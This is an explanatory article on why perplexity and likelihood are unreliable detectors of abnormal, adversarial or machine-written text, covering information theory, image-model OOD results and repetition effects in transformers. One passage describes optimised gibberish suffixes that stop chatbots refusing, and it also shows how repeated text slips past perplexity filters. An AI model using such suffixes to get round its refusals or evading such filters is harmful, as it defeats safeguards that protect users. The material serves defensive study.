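# Likelihood and perplexity as unreliable signals of abnormality in language models

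## What perplexity measures and how it became a test for abnormal data

Given the beginning of a sentence, a language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives a probability for the whole passage, and perplexity is the usual summary of the result. The better the model predicted the passage, the lower the perplexity. Engineers adopted the measure to compare language models, but many tools now use it to judge texts. They treat an unusual value as a sign that a passage comes from an unfamiliar source, that an attacker produced it, that it is unfit for training, or that a machine wrote it.

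Perplexity measures only how predictable a passage is to a particular model, which is different from how normal the passage is. Its value shifts with repetition, length, genre, whether the model has memorised the text, and the writer's command of a standard variety of the language. A detector based on perplexity can therefore accept predictable gibberish and flag normal writing that is hard to predict.

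### From token probabilities to perplexity

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At each position, it uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. To score an existing text, a program looks up the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole text is that of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with a sentence about three guys standing on a sidewalk, which has a much higher probability than the same words in scrambled order.

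Multiplying hundreds of numbers below one gives a product too small for a computer to store, so programs add logarithms instead. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities. Each logarithm is zero or negative, and reversing its sign gives the token's surprise, which is zero for a certain token and grows as the token becomes less probable. Natural logarithms give surprise in nats and base-two logarithms give it in bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

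Suppose a model is given "The train leaves" and assigns the following probabilities (invented for this example) to the next four tokens in the text.

| Token | Probability | Surprise in nats | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| at | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| noon | 0.25 | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| from | 0.1 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| Lisbon | 0.02 | 3.91 | 5.64 |
| Average | | 2.07 | 2.99 |

The four probabilities multiply to 0.00025, or one in 4,000, and the log-likelihood is −8.29 nats. Dividing by four and reversing the sign gives the average surprise, 2.07 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 7.95, which is also the fourth root of 4,000. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a guide from the company that runs the main platform for sharing models, gives the general formula, in which N is the number of tokens scored:

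$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})\right)$$

A perplexity of 7.95 means the model predicted the text about as well, on average, as if each token had been one of eight equally likely options. Four hundred tokens with the same mix of probabilities would have a log-likelihood of −829 nats, but their perplexity would still be 7.95. Total log-likelihood falls with almost every added token, so tools that compare texts of different lengths mostly use the average per token.

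The terms "language model" and "perplexity", in this sense, come from Fred Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM. Researchers used perplexity to compare models. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and scored each on another 1.5 million words from the paper. A model that used only the frequency of single words had a perplexity of 962, one that also used the preceding word had 170, and one that used the two preceding words had 109. The text was the same for all three, so the differences could only come from the models. A detector instead keeps one model, the scoring model, and varies the text. A difference in perplexity may then come from the text's subject, style or redundancy, or from a gap in the scoring model's training data, as easily as from anything abnormal.

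A perplexity value also depends on technical choices unrelated to the text, so it means little unless the reader knows which model produced it and how. Hugging Face scored one set of Wikipedia articles with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model that can take in 1,024 tokens at a time. The perplexity was 19.44 when the articles were cut into separate blocks of that length, and 16.44 when the blocks overlapped so that nearly every scored token had at least 512 tokens of context before it. A detector with a threshold of 18 would classify the same articles differently depending on which method was used. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 language models and found that differences in tokenization, the way text is cut into tokens, changed perplexity by up to 21.6%. Perplexity is also artificially low if the scoring model has already seen the text in training.

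### Entropy, divergence and the easy foreign source

Most sources of text are partly unpredictable even to someone who knows them perfectly, so some surprise is unavoidable. Entropy is the average surprise of a source under its true probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a race between eight horses. If all eight have equal chances, the entropy of the result is 3 bits. If the favourite has a one in 2 chance of winning, the next three have chances of one in 4, one in 8 and one in 16, and the last four have one in 64 each, the entropy is 2 bits. No forecaster can average less surprise than that over many races, and one who uses the wrong odds will average more.

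The excess has an exact form. Write q for the true probabilities of the source that produces the data and p for the probabilities of the model that scores them. The average surprise of the model on that source is

$$-\sum_x q(x)\log p(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x q(x)\log q(x)}_{H(q)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}}_{D(q\,\|\,p)}$$

Replacing log p with log q minus log(q/p) splits the cross-entropy into two terms. The first, H(q), is the entropy of the source and does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise. This divergence comes close to what people mean by "foreign to the model".

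Training lowers the average surprise, which is the sum of entropy and divergence, only on the training source. The entropy of that source is constant, so lowering the average surprise is the same as lowering the divergence, and engineers can ignore the entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, pointed out that this is no longer true for out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a different source with its own entropy. If that entropy is low enough, the OOD data will score as more likely than the training data. This can happen even with a perfect model, one whose divergence on its training source is zero.

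A toy language from Jurafsky and Martin has three words, and the model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and "green" and "blue" 0.1 each. If the training source has exactly those frequencies, its entropy is 0.64 nats and its divergence from the model is zero, so its perplexity is 1.89. A foreign source that produces only "red" has zero entropy and a divergence of 0.22 nats, so its perplexity is 1.25. The foreign source therefore has lower perplexity than the training source, even though the model describes the training source perfectly.

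Real text gives the same result when the sources differ enough in entropy. The figures below are invented values, in nats per token, for a model trained on news reports.

| Source | Entropy | Divergence from the model | Average surprise | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News reports like those in training | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 24.5 |
| Automatic tide notices | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| Experimental poetry | 3.3 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 121.5 |

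The tide notices and the poems have the same divergence from the model, but a filter that flags high perplexity would catch the poems and rate the tide notices as more normal than the news. Splitting an observed score into its two parts would solve the problem, but it requires the true probabilities of the unknown source, which someone with a single suspicious text can't get.

### A score and a threshold

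Adding a threshold to perplexity makes it a detector. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, treat such a detector as a statistical test that computes a number from one input and rejects the input if the number falls on the wrong side of the threshold. Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The false positive rate is the share of normal texts that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share it flags of the texts it is meant to catch.

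Suppose a filter flags every text with a perplexity above 50, and in a trial it flags 30 of 1,000 normal texts and 80 of 100 abnormal ones. Its false positive rate is 3% and its detection rate is 80%, and 30 of the 110 flagged texts are normal. With the same 1,000 normal texts but only 10 abnormal ones, the same rates would give 30 wrong flags and 8 correct ones, so a flagged text can be more likely normal than abnormal even when the false positive rate is low.

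Lowering the perplexity threshold raises the detection rate, but it also raises the false positive rate. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random abnormal text above a random normal one. If three normal texts have perplexities of 12, 20 and 35 and two abnormal texts have perplexities of 30 and 90, the abnormal text ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the score separates the two groups in the wrong direction, with abnormal texts usually ranked below normal ones.

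The entropy identity describes averages, but individual texts vary around them. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accounted for this variation with Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often a random quantity strays far from its mean. If the foreign data's log-likelihood is higher by μ on average, and the variances of the two groups add up to σ², then a random foreign item has a higher log-likelihood than a random normal one with a probability of at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the tide notice example, the average surprise per token is 0.9 nats lower for the notices than for news. If the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound is 1 − 0.08/0.81, or about 0.90, so a filter that flags high perplexity would have an AUROC of at most 0.10.

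An AUROC applies only to the pair of sources it was measured on. Zhang and colleagues proved that for practically any score, even one computed from the true probabilities of the normal source, there are foreign sources on which a detector does no better than guessing. For example, if a thousand texts have the same probability under the normal source, a foreign source can put their combined probability on one of them without changing the distribution of scores. No detector can therefore work on every kind of abnormal text, and any reported success holds only for the kinds that were tested.

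### High perplexity as a warning, and low perplexity as a warning

People who build detectors read the score in two opposite directions.

In computer security, high perplexity serves as a warning sign. Some attacks on chatbots append to a harmful request a string of characters that an optimisation program has found, by trial, to stop the model from refusing. Such strings usually look like gibberish, so *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) proposed rejecting prompts with high perplexity, measured either over the whole prompt or in successive windows to catch a short stretch of nonsense in a long message. Filters for unfamiliar inputs and poor training data commonly use high perplexity in the same way. The method requires little extra computation, since a model that processes a prompt can produce the token probabilities as a by-product. However,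 *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics have naturally high perplexity and may cause many false positives.

Detectors of machine-written text flag low perplexity. A language model writes by choosing tokens it gives high probability, so a similar model should be able to predict its output easily. GPTZero, a company that sells such a detector, illustrates this in *What is Perplexity and Burstiness* with a sentence that begins "Hi there, I am an AI". A language model would most likely continue with "assistant", which gives low perplexity, whereas "potato" gives much higher perplexity and so suggests a human author. According to GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, the company replaced the measure with a deep-learning system in autumn 2023.

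Researchers still use the plain likelihood score as a baseline for new methods. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) describes it as the average log-probability per token, with higher values suggesting machine-written text. It also lists related scores based on the same probabilities. One uses each token's rank among the model's candidates, and another uses the entropy of the candidate list. Low values of either count as signs of machine-written text. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of machine-written Chinese text, explains that the likelihood score assumes machine-written text tends to follow the generator's learned distribution more closely than human text does.

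The attack filter will probably pass a passage with a perplexity of 8, while the authorship detector will probably flag it as possible model output. At a perplexity of 300, the results reverse. These results are compatible because the first tool compares ordinary prompts with optimised gibberish and the second compares human prose with model output. But when both tools are used, ordinary human writing passes only if its perplexity falls within a middle band, and someone has to choose the limits of that band. Very plain writing or a pasted page of code can fall outside it, even though the person has done nothing unusual.

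### The precedent from image models

The proposal to flag improbable inputs is older than either of these uses. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) noted that input that differs from the training data is a likely source of errors when neural networks are used in industry. Bishop described a way to measure an input's novelty and tried it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. Later researchers drew from this work a method that trains a second model to estimate how probable each input is and declines to make a prediction when the estimate is too low. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain why this looked sound. Training raises the likelihood of the training data, and total probability is fixed, so one might expect lower likelihood everywhere else.

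Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested that expectation in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained three kinds of image model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored photographs of house numbers from SVHN. Glow turns an image into random noise by reversible steps and gives an exact likelihood. PixelCNN predicts an image value by value, much as a language model predicts tokens. A variational autoencoder compresses the image into a short code and rebuilds it, and its likelihood is approximate. All three models gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photographs they had trained on.

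The measure in these experiments was bits per dimension, the surprise in bits divided by the number of colour values in the image. It corresponds to average surprise per token, and lower again means more likely. (For images the models supply a probability density, but the comparison works in the same way.) These are the results for Glow:

| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Images scored | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST |
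|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.46 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing), test images | 2.96 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.39 | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.83 |
| Random noise | 15.77 | Random noise | 8.69 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a gap of 1.07 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted toward higher likelihood, so a few odd pictures do not explain the gap. Nalisnick and colleagues averaged five separately trained Glow models and got nearly the same result. They also tracked the scores during training and never found CIFAR-10 scoring higher than SVHN, so stopping earlier would not have helped. Glow models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than their own data.

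The score could still detect some abnormal data, since a filter for improbable images would have rejected the random noise. The error also depended on which dataset the model was trained on. A Glow model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood, as the older proposal predicts, and a researcher who had tried only that pairing would have reported that the detector worked. Zhang and colleagues note that when the datasets are swapped, detection by likelihood does worse than chance.

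Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang independently reported the same reversal for Glow in 2018. Six years later, Kamkari and colleagues confirmed it for newer flow models, the family that includes Glow, and for diffusion models, the type behind many image generators. They also point out that, puzzlingly, the models never generate pictures like the foreign ones that receive such high likelihoods. Researchers still dispute why image models behave this way, and some of the proposed causes apply only to images.

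Nalisnick and colleagues also scored images with no content. The model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned a uniform grey square 0.59 bits per dimension, making it far more likely than the photographs or the house numbers. The model trained on clothing assigned a uniform black square 0.34 bits per dimension.

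## How repetition makes a text predictable to a language model

Once a phrase has appeared in a passage, a language model can predict later copies from the earlier one, even if the phrase is a string of random tokens. The passage's perplexity therefore falls as the phrase repeats.

### How an earlier copy raises the next token's probability

Most current language models are transformers, in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is predicting. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that together copy text. If a passage contains "copper lantern" and, some lines later, "copper" again, these heads make the model more likely to predict "lantern" next.

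1. At the first "lantern", a head in an early layer records that the preceding token was "copper".
2. At the second "copper", a head in a later layer, the induction head, searches the passage for a position with that record and finds "lantern".
3. The induction head raises the probability of "lantern" as the next token.
4. If "lantern" does come next, the same search finds whatever followed it the first time, and so on to the end of the copy.

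This is useful for ordinary writing. If a text has already mentioned Michael Jordan, for example, the next "Michael" is probably followed by "Jordan" rather than "Jackson" or "Faraday" (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025).

The rule works for any pair of tokens. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time, and it must make that token more likely. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports such a test on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, using 50 random tokens repeated four times. Each head's score was the average share of its attention that went to the correct earlier token. About 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more, and some scored as high as 0.98.

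Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads form abruptly, early in training, in models with more than one layer. Disabling these heads in small models greatly reduced how much the models benefited from earlier context. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

Researchers had measured how repetition affects probabilities before anyone identified the heads. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, regardless of length, and also for randomly sampled phrases.

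Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and gave it 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens, each repeated 100 times. In all three groups, after a single earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens were already more probable than on their first appearance. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it reached a ceiling. Xu and colleagues called this self-reinforcement. It was stronger for sentences that were fairly probable to begin with, so the probability of real sentences rose faster than that of random tokens.

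More recent work suggests that induction heads are only part of the mechanism. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave the openings of 16,000 ordinary sentences to Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, and had it always choose the most probable next token. The output became repetitive in 82% of cases. They then took the looping phrases out of context and presented each one twice in a row, which made the model continue with exactly the same words. Probability rose from cycle to cycle in both conditions, but it started high in the spontaneous loops and much lower after the pasted copies. Two attention heads contributed in both conditions, while others contributed in only one. Some heads counteracted the pasted repetition, more strongly with each cycle, but did not stop the rise. Repeated text submitted to a detector is more like the pasted condition, so its early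 copies may still be fairly improbable to the model.

Individual neurons also play a part. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) located neurons associated with repetition in three models and compared their positions with those of the induction heads. The positions partly overlapped in Gemma-2B but did not align strongly in Pythia or LLaMA. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a 2025 finding by Doan and colleagues that such neurons are often downstream of induction heads and amplify the copying signal. The survey also describes a theory of "induction head toxicity", in which induction heads come to dominate the output and suppress the contributions of other heads.

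### Ten copies of gibberish against ordinary prose

As a hypothetical example, suppose a string of 20 random tokens has a loss of 10 nats per token when it first appears, and every token in later copies has a loss of 0.05 nats, a probability of about 95%. With ten copies, the first contributes 200 nats and the other nine contribute 9 nats in total. That makes 209 nats over 200 tokens, an average of 1.045, so the perplexity is about 2.8.

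| Text | Tokens | Average surprise in nats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string, once | 20 | 10.00 | 22,026 |
| Two copies | 40 | 5.03 | 152 |
| Three copies | 60 | 3.37 | 29 |
| Four copies | 80 | 2.54 | 12.6 |
| Ten copies | 200 | 1.045 | 2.8 |
| Ordinary prose | 200 | 3.00 | 20.1 |

A filter that flags perplexity above 50 would catch one or two copies of the string but pass three. With four or more copies, the gibberish has lower perplexity than the prose. A real model's predictions would improve more gradually during the second copy, but this changes little. If each token in that copy had a surprisal of 2 nats, the perplexity of the ten copies would still be only about 3.5. A model sampling freely would almost never produce this text, because it would first have to sample the 20 improbable tokens. File compressors exploit the same redundancy, which is why some corrections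 compare a text's likelihood with its compressed size.

Looping text from real models gets similarly low scores. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web documents by always choosing the most probable token. About 74% of the continuations ended with a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.28% of the human texts. The model's perplexity was 1.50 on its own output and 12.38 on human writing. Always choosing the most probable token lowers perplexity even without loops, so the loops do not explain the whole difference.

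In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) had Pythia-6.9B continue quotations from Wikipedia and used standalone perplexity, computed without the preceding text, to judge how human-like the results were. They found incidentally that looping output had "surprisingly low standalone perplexity values", and concluded that perplexity alone is a poor detector of degenerate text. They show one example of a loop and give no rate, so this evidence is anecdotal, although it agrees with the larger experiments. They also found the reverse error, where sensible text scores as surprising. The fragment "random cipher digit stream (key", which makes sense in an article on cryptography, averaged more than 12 bits of surprise per token.

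### Repetition, length and punctuation in Wikipedia passages

Some researchers use low perplexity as a measure of good writing. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested this use in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* by damaging good text and measuring how its perplexity changed. They used GPT-2 Large to score 2,786 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of well-regarded Wikipedia articles. The passages averaged 86.5 tokens and ranged from 3 to 481. In the main experiment, they repeated the last one, five or ten tokens of every passage.

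| Tokens repeated | Extra copies | Mean perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 412 | |
| Last 1 | 1 | 235 | 70.2% |
| Last 1 | 3 | 87.8 | 24.6% |
| Last 1 | 12 | 34.9 | 0.4% |
| Last 5 | 1 | 50.2 | 39.2% |
| Last 5 | 12 | 8.4 | 0% |
| Last 10 | 1 | 35.7 | 2.4% |
| Last 10 | 12 | 4.8 | 0% |

Repeating the last ten tokens of each passage 12 times cut the mean perplexity from 412 to 4.8, and no passage became harder to predict. Repeating whole passages two, three or four times also lowered their perplexity substantially.

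In the row for a single repeated token, the mean fell from 412 to 235 even though perplexity rose in 70% of the passages. This can happen because a few extreme values dominate the mean; the standard deviation of the original scores was 3,546. For example, if nine passages have a perplexity of 50 and one very short passage has 5,000, the mean is 545. If an extra token raises the nine to 55 and lowers the short one to 2,000, the mean drops to about 250, although nine of the ten scores rose. One duplicated token therefore raises GPT-2's perplexity on a typical passage, and a filter could in principle detect it.

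The copying rule probably explains this. When a final full stop appears twice, the passage usually contains no earlier example of one full stop following another, so an induction head has nothing to copy. Further full stops do have an earlier example, so the share of passages with higher perplexity falls from 70% with one extra copy to 25% with three. When the repeated span is ten tokens long, only the start of the first copy lacks an earlier match, and perplexity rises in just 2.4% of passages.

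Length complicates the result because repetition also makes a passage longer. Wang and colleagues found that perplexity tends to fall with length even in undamaged text. Scores for passages of fewer than 25 tokens varied widely, mostly between 100 and 1,000, while scores for passages of more than 100 tokens were relatively stable. Early tokens are hard to predict because the model has little context for them, and a short text consists mostly of early tokens. For instance, two consecutive sentences about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 when scored separately, but a perplexity of 60.6 when scored together.

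Repeating the last ten tokens 12 times more than doubled the average length, to 196 tokens, and some of the fall in mean perplexity must come from the longer context. But longer context alone does not bring Wikipedia text near 4.8, since the same model scored between 16 and 19 on far longer blocks of Wikipedia articles in Hugging Face's test. The drop to 4.8 can be explained if the model predicts the copied tokens almost perfectly. If it gave every added token a probability of 1, the perplexity of an average-length passage would fall from 33 to about 4.7.

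The last experiment tested punctuation on a different selection of passages, which had a mean perplexity of 169. Deleting only the final punctuation mark raised the mean to 280, and deleting all punctuation raised it to 690. Outliers probably inflate these means too, but the changes were largest for short passages. A perplexity filter could therefore rate a short message without a full stop as more suspicious than a page of repeated nonsense.

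### Why models learn to continue a repetition

Ordinary documents repeat names, technical terms and set phrases, so a model that copies from context predicts these documents better. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) proposes that repeated word pairs in the training text are essential for induction heads to form. The paper measures how often a token recurs within a context and how reliably the same token follows it each time.

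Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, make the strongest experimental case that repetitive training data causes repetitive output. They sorted each of five text collections by the share of word pairs that occur more than once, divided it into six parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text, with more than ten times as much repetition as the data contained. Because this correlation could have other causes, they also hid repeated phrases from the attention heads during training. On Wikipedia articles, this cut the share of repeated word pairs in the model's output from 47% to 10%, while hiding randomly chosen words at the same rate cut it only to 38%. Hiding repeated phrases also raised perplexity on real articles from 22.0 to 28.3, presumably because the model could rely less on copying names and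 terms.

Another possible cause is the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting one token at a time. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that human text is not the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious. If so, training a model only to predict the next token would favour safe continuations over informative ones, and making the model larger would not solve the problem. Li and colleagues replied that remedies that change the objective work because they penalise repetition in the training data. The two explanations seem compatible to me.

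 The objective rewards anything that lowers surprise, and the repetition in ordinary writing makes copying one of the things that do.

Neither explanation fully covers text that repeats the same sentence over and over, which is rare in well-edited writing. Xu and colleagues found that consecutive repeated sentences made up 0.02% of their model's training data, yet the model readily predicted the hundredth copy of a random string. Some commentators argue that this prediction is correct. An author would not normally write a sentence five times in a row, but once a text contains five copies, a sixth is a reasonable prediction. Unlike most strange text, repeated text has one obvious continuation.

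Suppose one document in 10,000 is a looping file, in which each sentence repeats with a probability of 0.9, and that in all other documents an immediate repeat has a probability of 0.001. Each repeat multiplies the odds that the document is a looping file by 900. The probability is about 8% after one repeat and about 99% after two. The next sentence is then easy to predict, even though the text as a whole is still abnormal.

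This argument explains the results with random tokens well, though it is reasoning rather than experimental evidence. It also does not imply that repetition must score highly. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on artificially repeated sentences, with a penalty that trained it to give each copy a lower probability than the one before. The model then repeated itself less, and its perplexity on ordinary text did not get worse. Teaching a model when to stop copying therefore seems to harm its predictions on ordinary text less than weakening its ability to copy would, and a scoring model trained this way might assign low probability to loops.

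### Larger and newer models

Larger models repeat themselves less. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, asked models from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families for more facts than they could supply, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings. Small models mostly repeated earlier items, while larger ones invented false items instead. When the prompt did not ask for a fixed number of items, repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7 and false items rose from 2.9 to 6.2 as the Pythia models got larger. Longer training and instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, had the same effect. Even the stronger models tended to move from correct facts to false ones and then to repetition as an answer grew longer.

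These experiments measured how often models produce repetition, which is separate from the probability they assign to it. A model that seldom starts a loop may still assign high probability to one that someone else has written. Ivgi and colleagues note that a model's uncertainty may not show in its output scores, because falling back on repetition can raise the scores of the repeated tokens. Perplexity can therefore be low even when the model lacks knowledge. The researchers also used a simpler measure, the number of distinct tokens divided by the total number of tokens. Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens typically scored 0.7 to 0.8. Ten copies of a string of 20 different tokens would score 0.1, so this measure can identify repeated gibberish that has low perplexity.

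Loops became common again with reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open models on competition mathematics and counted an answer as looping if a 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. When the models always output the most probable token, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers and one with 32 billion looped in 37%.

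Pipis and colleagues trace many loops to steps that are hard to learn. Suppose the training examples make progress 80% of the time and restate an earlier fact 20% of the time, but the model has not learned which of ten possible steps is the right one. It spreads the 80% evenly over all ten, giving 8% to each, so restating becomes the most probable choice at 20%. Once repetition has begun, the model's confidence in continuing it grows, which they describe as a catalyst for looping.

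In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) observed this change directly in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The entropy of the model's next-token predictions dropped toward zero at the start of a loop. Across 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, the model looped in 56% of cases, compared with 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with extended reasoning on. The two commercial models have since been superseded, and their loop rates do not measure the probability they would give to repeated text.

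Open models released up to 2025 still assign high probability to repetition once it is under way. None of these studies scored repeated text with a frontier model from late 2026, and the fall in loop rates is not evidence that such a model would assign it low probability. Many detectors would not benefit from an improvement anyway, because they may score text with an older model. Wang and colleagues, for example, chose GPT-2, released in 2019, because it was the mainstream choice for computing perplexity.

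## Why the most probable text is often not normal text

Ten copies of a random string can have a far lower perplexity than ordinary prose, yet a language model sampled freely would almost never produce them. This is because the probability of one particular text differs from the total probability of all texts of that kind.

### The all-heads sequence

Suppose a coin lands heads three times in four, and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, because heads is the more likely result on each toss.

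| Heads in 100 tosses | Probability of one such sequence | Number of such sequences | Probability of getting this many heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 90 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 0.00009 |
| 75 | 3.8 × 10⁻²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 0.09 |
| 60 | 2.6 × 10⁻³² | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 0.0004 |

The all-heads sequence is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. It still turns up only about once in three trillion attempts, because it is just one of an enormous number of possible sequences. About 98% of attempts give between 65 and 85 heads.

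The entropy of this coin is 0.56 nats per toss. Sequences with 65 to 85 heads have an average surprise of 0.45 to 0.67 nats per toss, close to the entropy, whereas all heads has 0.29. Information theorists call the sequences whose average surprise lies within a small margin ε of the entropy H the typical set:

$$\left|\,-\frac{1}{n}\log p(x_1,\dots,x_n) - H\,\right| \le \varepsilon$$

For long sequences, the typical set has roughly $e^{nH}$ members, each with a probability of roughly $e^{-nH}$, and together they account for nearly all the probability. The mode, the single most probable sequence, can lie outside the set because its probability is too far above $e^{-nH}$.

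### Counting gibberish and prose

The same count applies to the earlier example of a random 20-token string repeated ten times. Each token had a surprise of 10 nats in the first copy and 0.05 nats in every later copy, for a total of 209 nats. One such text therefore has a probability of $e^{-209}$. A particular 200-token prose passage at 3 nats per token has a probability of $e^{-600}$, which is about $10^{170}$ times smaller.

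However, there are far fewer gibberish texts. A token with a surprise of 10 nats has a probability of $e^{-10}$. Because the probabilities at each position add up to one, at most $e^{10}$ tokens, about 22,000, can have that probability at any position. Over 20 positions this allows at most $e^{200}$ strings, and the nine later copies add no choices.

| Kind of 200-token text | Probability of one text | Number of texts | Total probability |
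|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20-token string, ten copies | $e^{-209}$ | at most $e^{200}$ | at most $e^{-9}$, about 1 in 8,100 |
| Prose at 3 nats per token | $e^{-600}$ | about $e^{600}$ | close to 1 |

The prose row assumes that nearly everything the model writes is prose with about this level of surprise. The gibberish row assumes exactly the surprise values above. Its bound is very loose because it allows improbable tokens to have all the probability at each of the first 20 positions. If they had 1% at each position instead, the total would be about $10^{-44}$. The bound doesn't cover loops of sensible phrases, which start from probable tokens and which models sometimes write.

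### Empty translations

Researchers found bad modes in machine translation, where programs had long tried to output the most probable translation. Checking every candidate was impossible, so the programs used beam search, which builds translations token by token and keeps only the few most probable partial ones at each step. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced a way to find the true mode. Adding a token cannot raise a translation's probability, so the search dropped any partial translation already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

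They applied this search to a model that translated 2,169 English news sentences into German. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, and higher scores are better.

| Search method | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, ten candidates | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

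The model's most probable translation was empty, containing only the end-of-sentence marker, for more than half of the sentences and for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. With a larger and more accurate model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences. Beam search gave good translations because it usually failed to find the most probable one.

Stahlberg and Byrne attributed this to a bias toward short output. When they required a translation to be more than a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable translations were still much too short. But when they fixed the length to that of the human translation, the most probable translations were good. Exact search, which finds these translations, scored 37.9 BLEU against 37.0 for beam search on the 48% of sentences included in that test.

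### A bad mode without a bad model

A model can have a bad mode even if it has learned its training source perfectly, according to Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*. Suppose a task has N equally good outputs, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead, chosen at random. A perfect model gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/10. The bad outputs become the most probable ones when

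$$\varepsilon > \frac{10}{N+10}$$

If a short sentence has 20 good translations, the most probable output can still be good when up to a third of the training examples are bad. A scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ possible abstracts, in which case a 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ share of bad examples is enough to make the most probable output bad. If one example in a trillion were bad, the most probable abstract would therefore be bad, although someone sampling from the model would see a bad one only once in a trillion tries.

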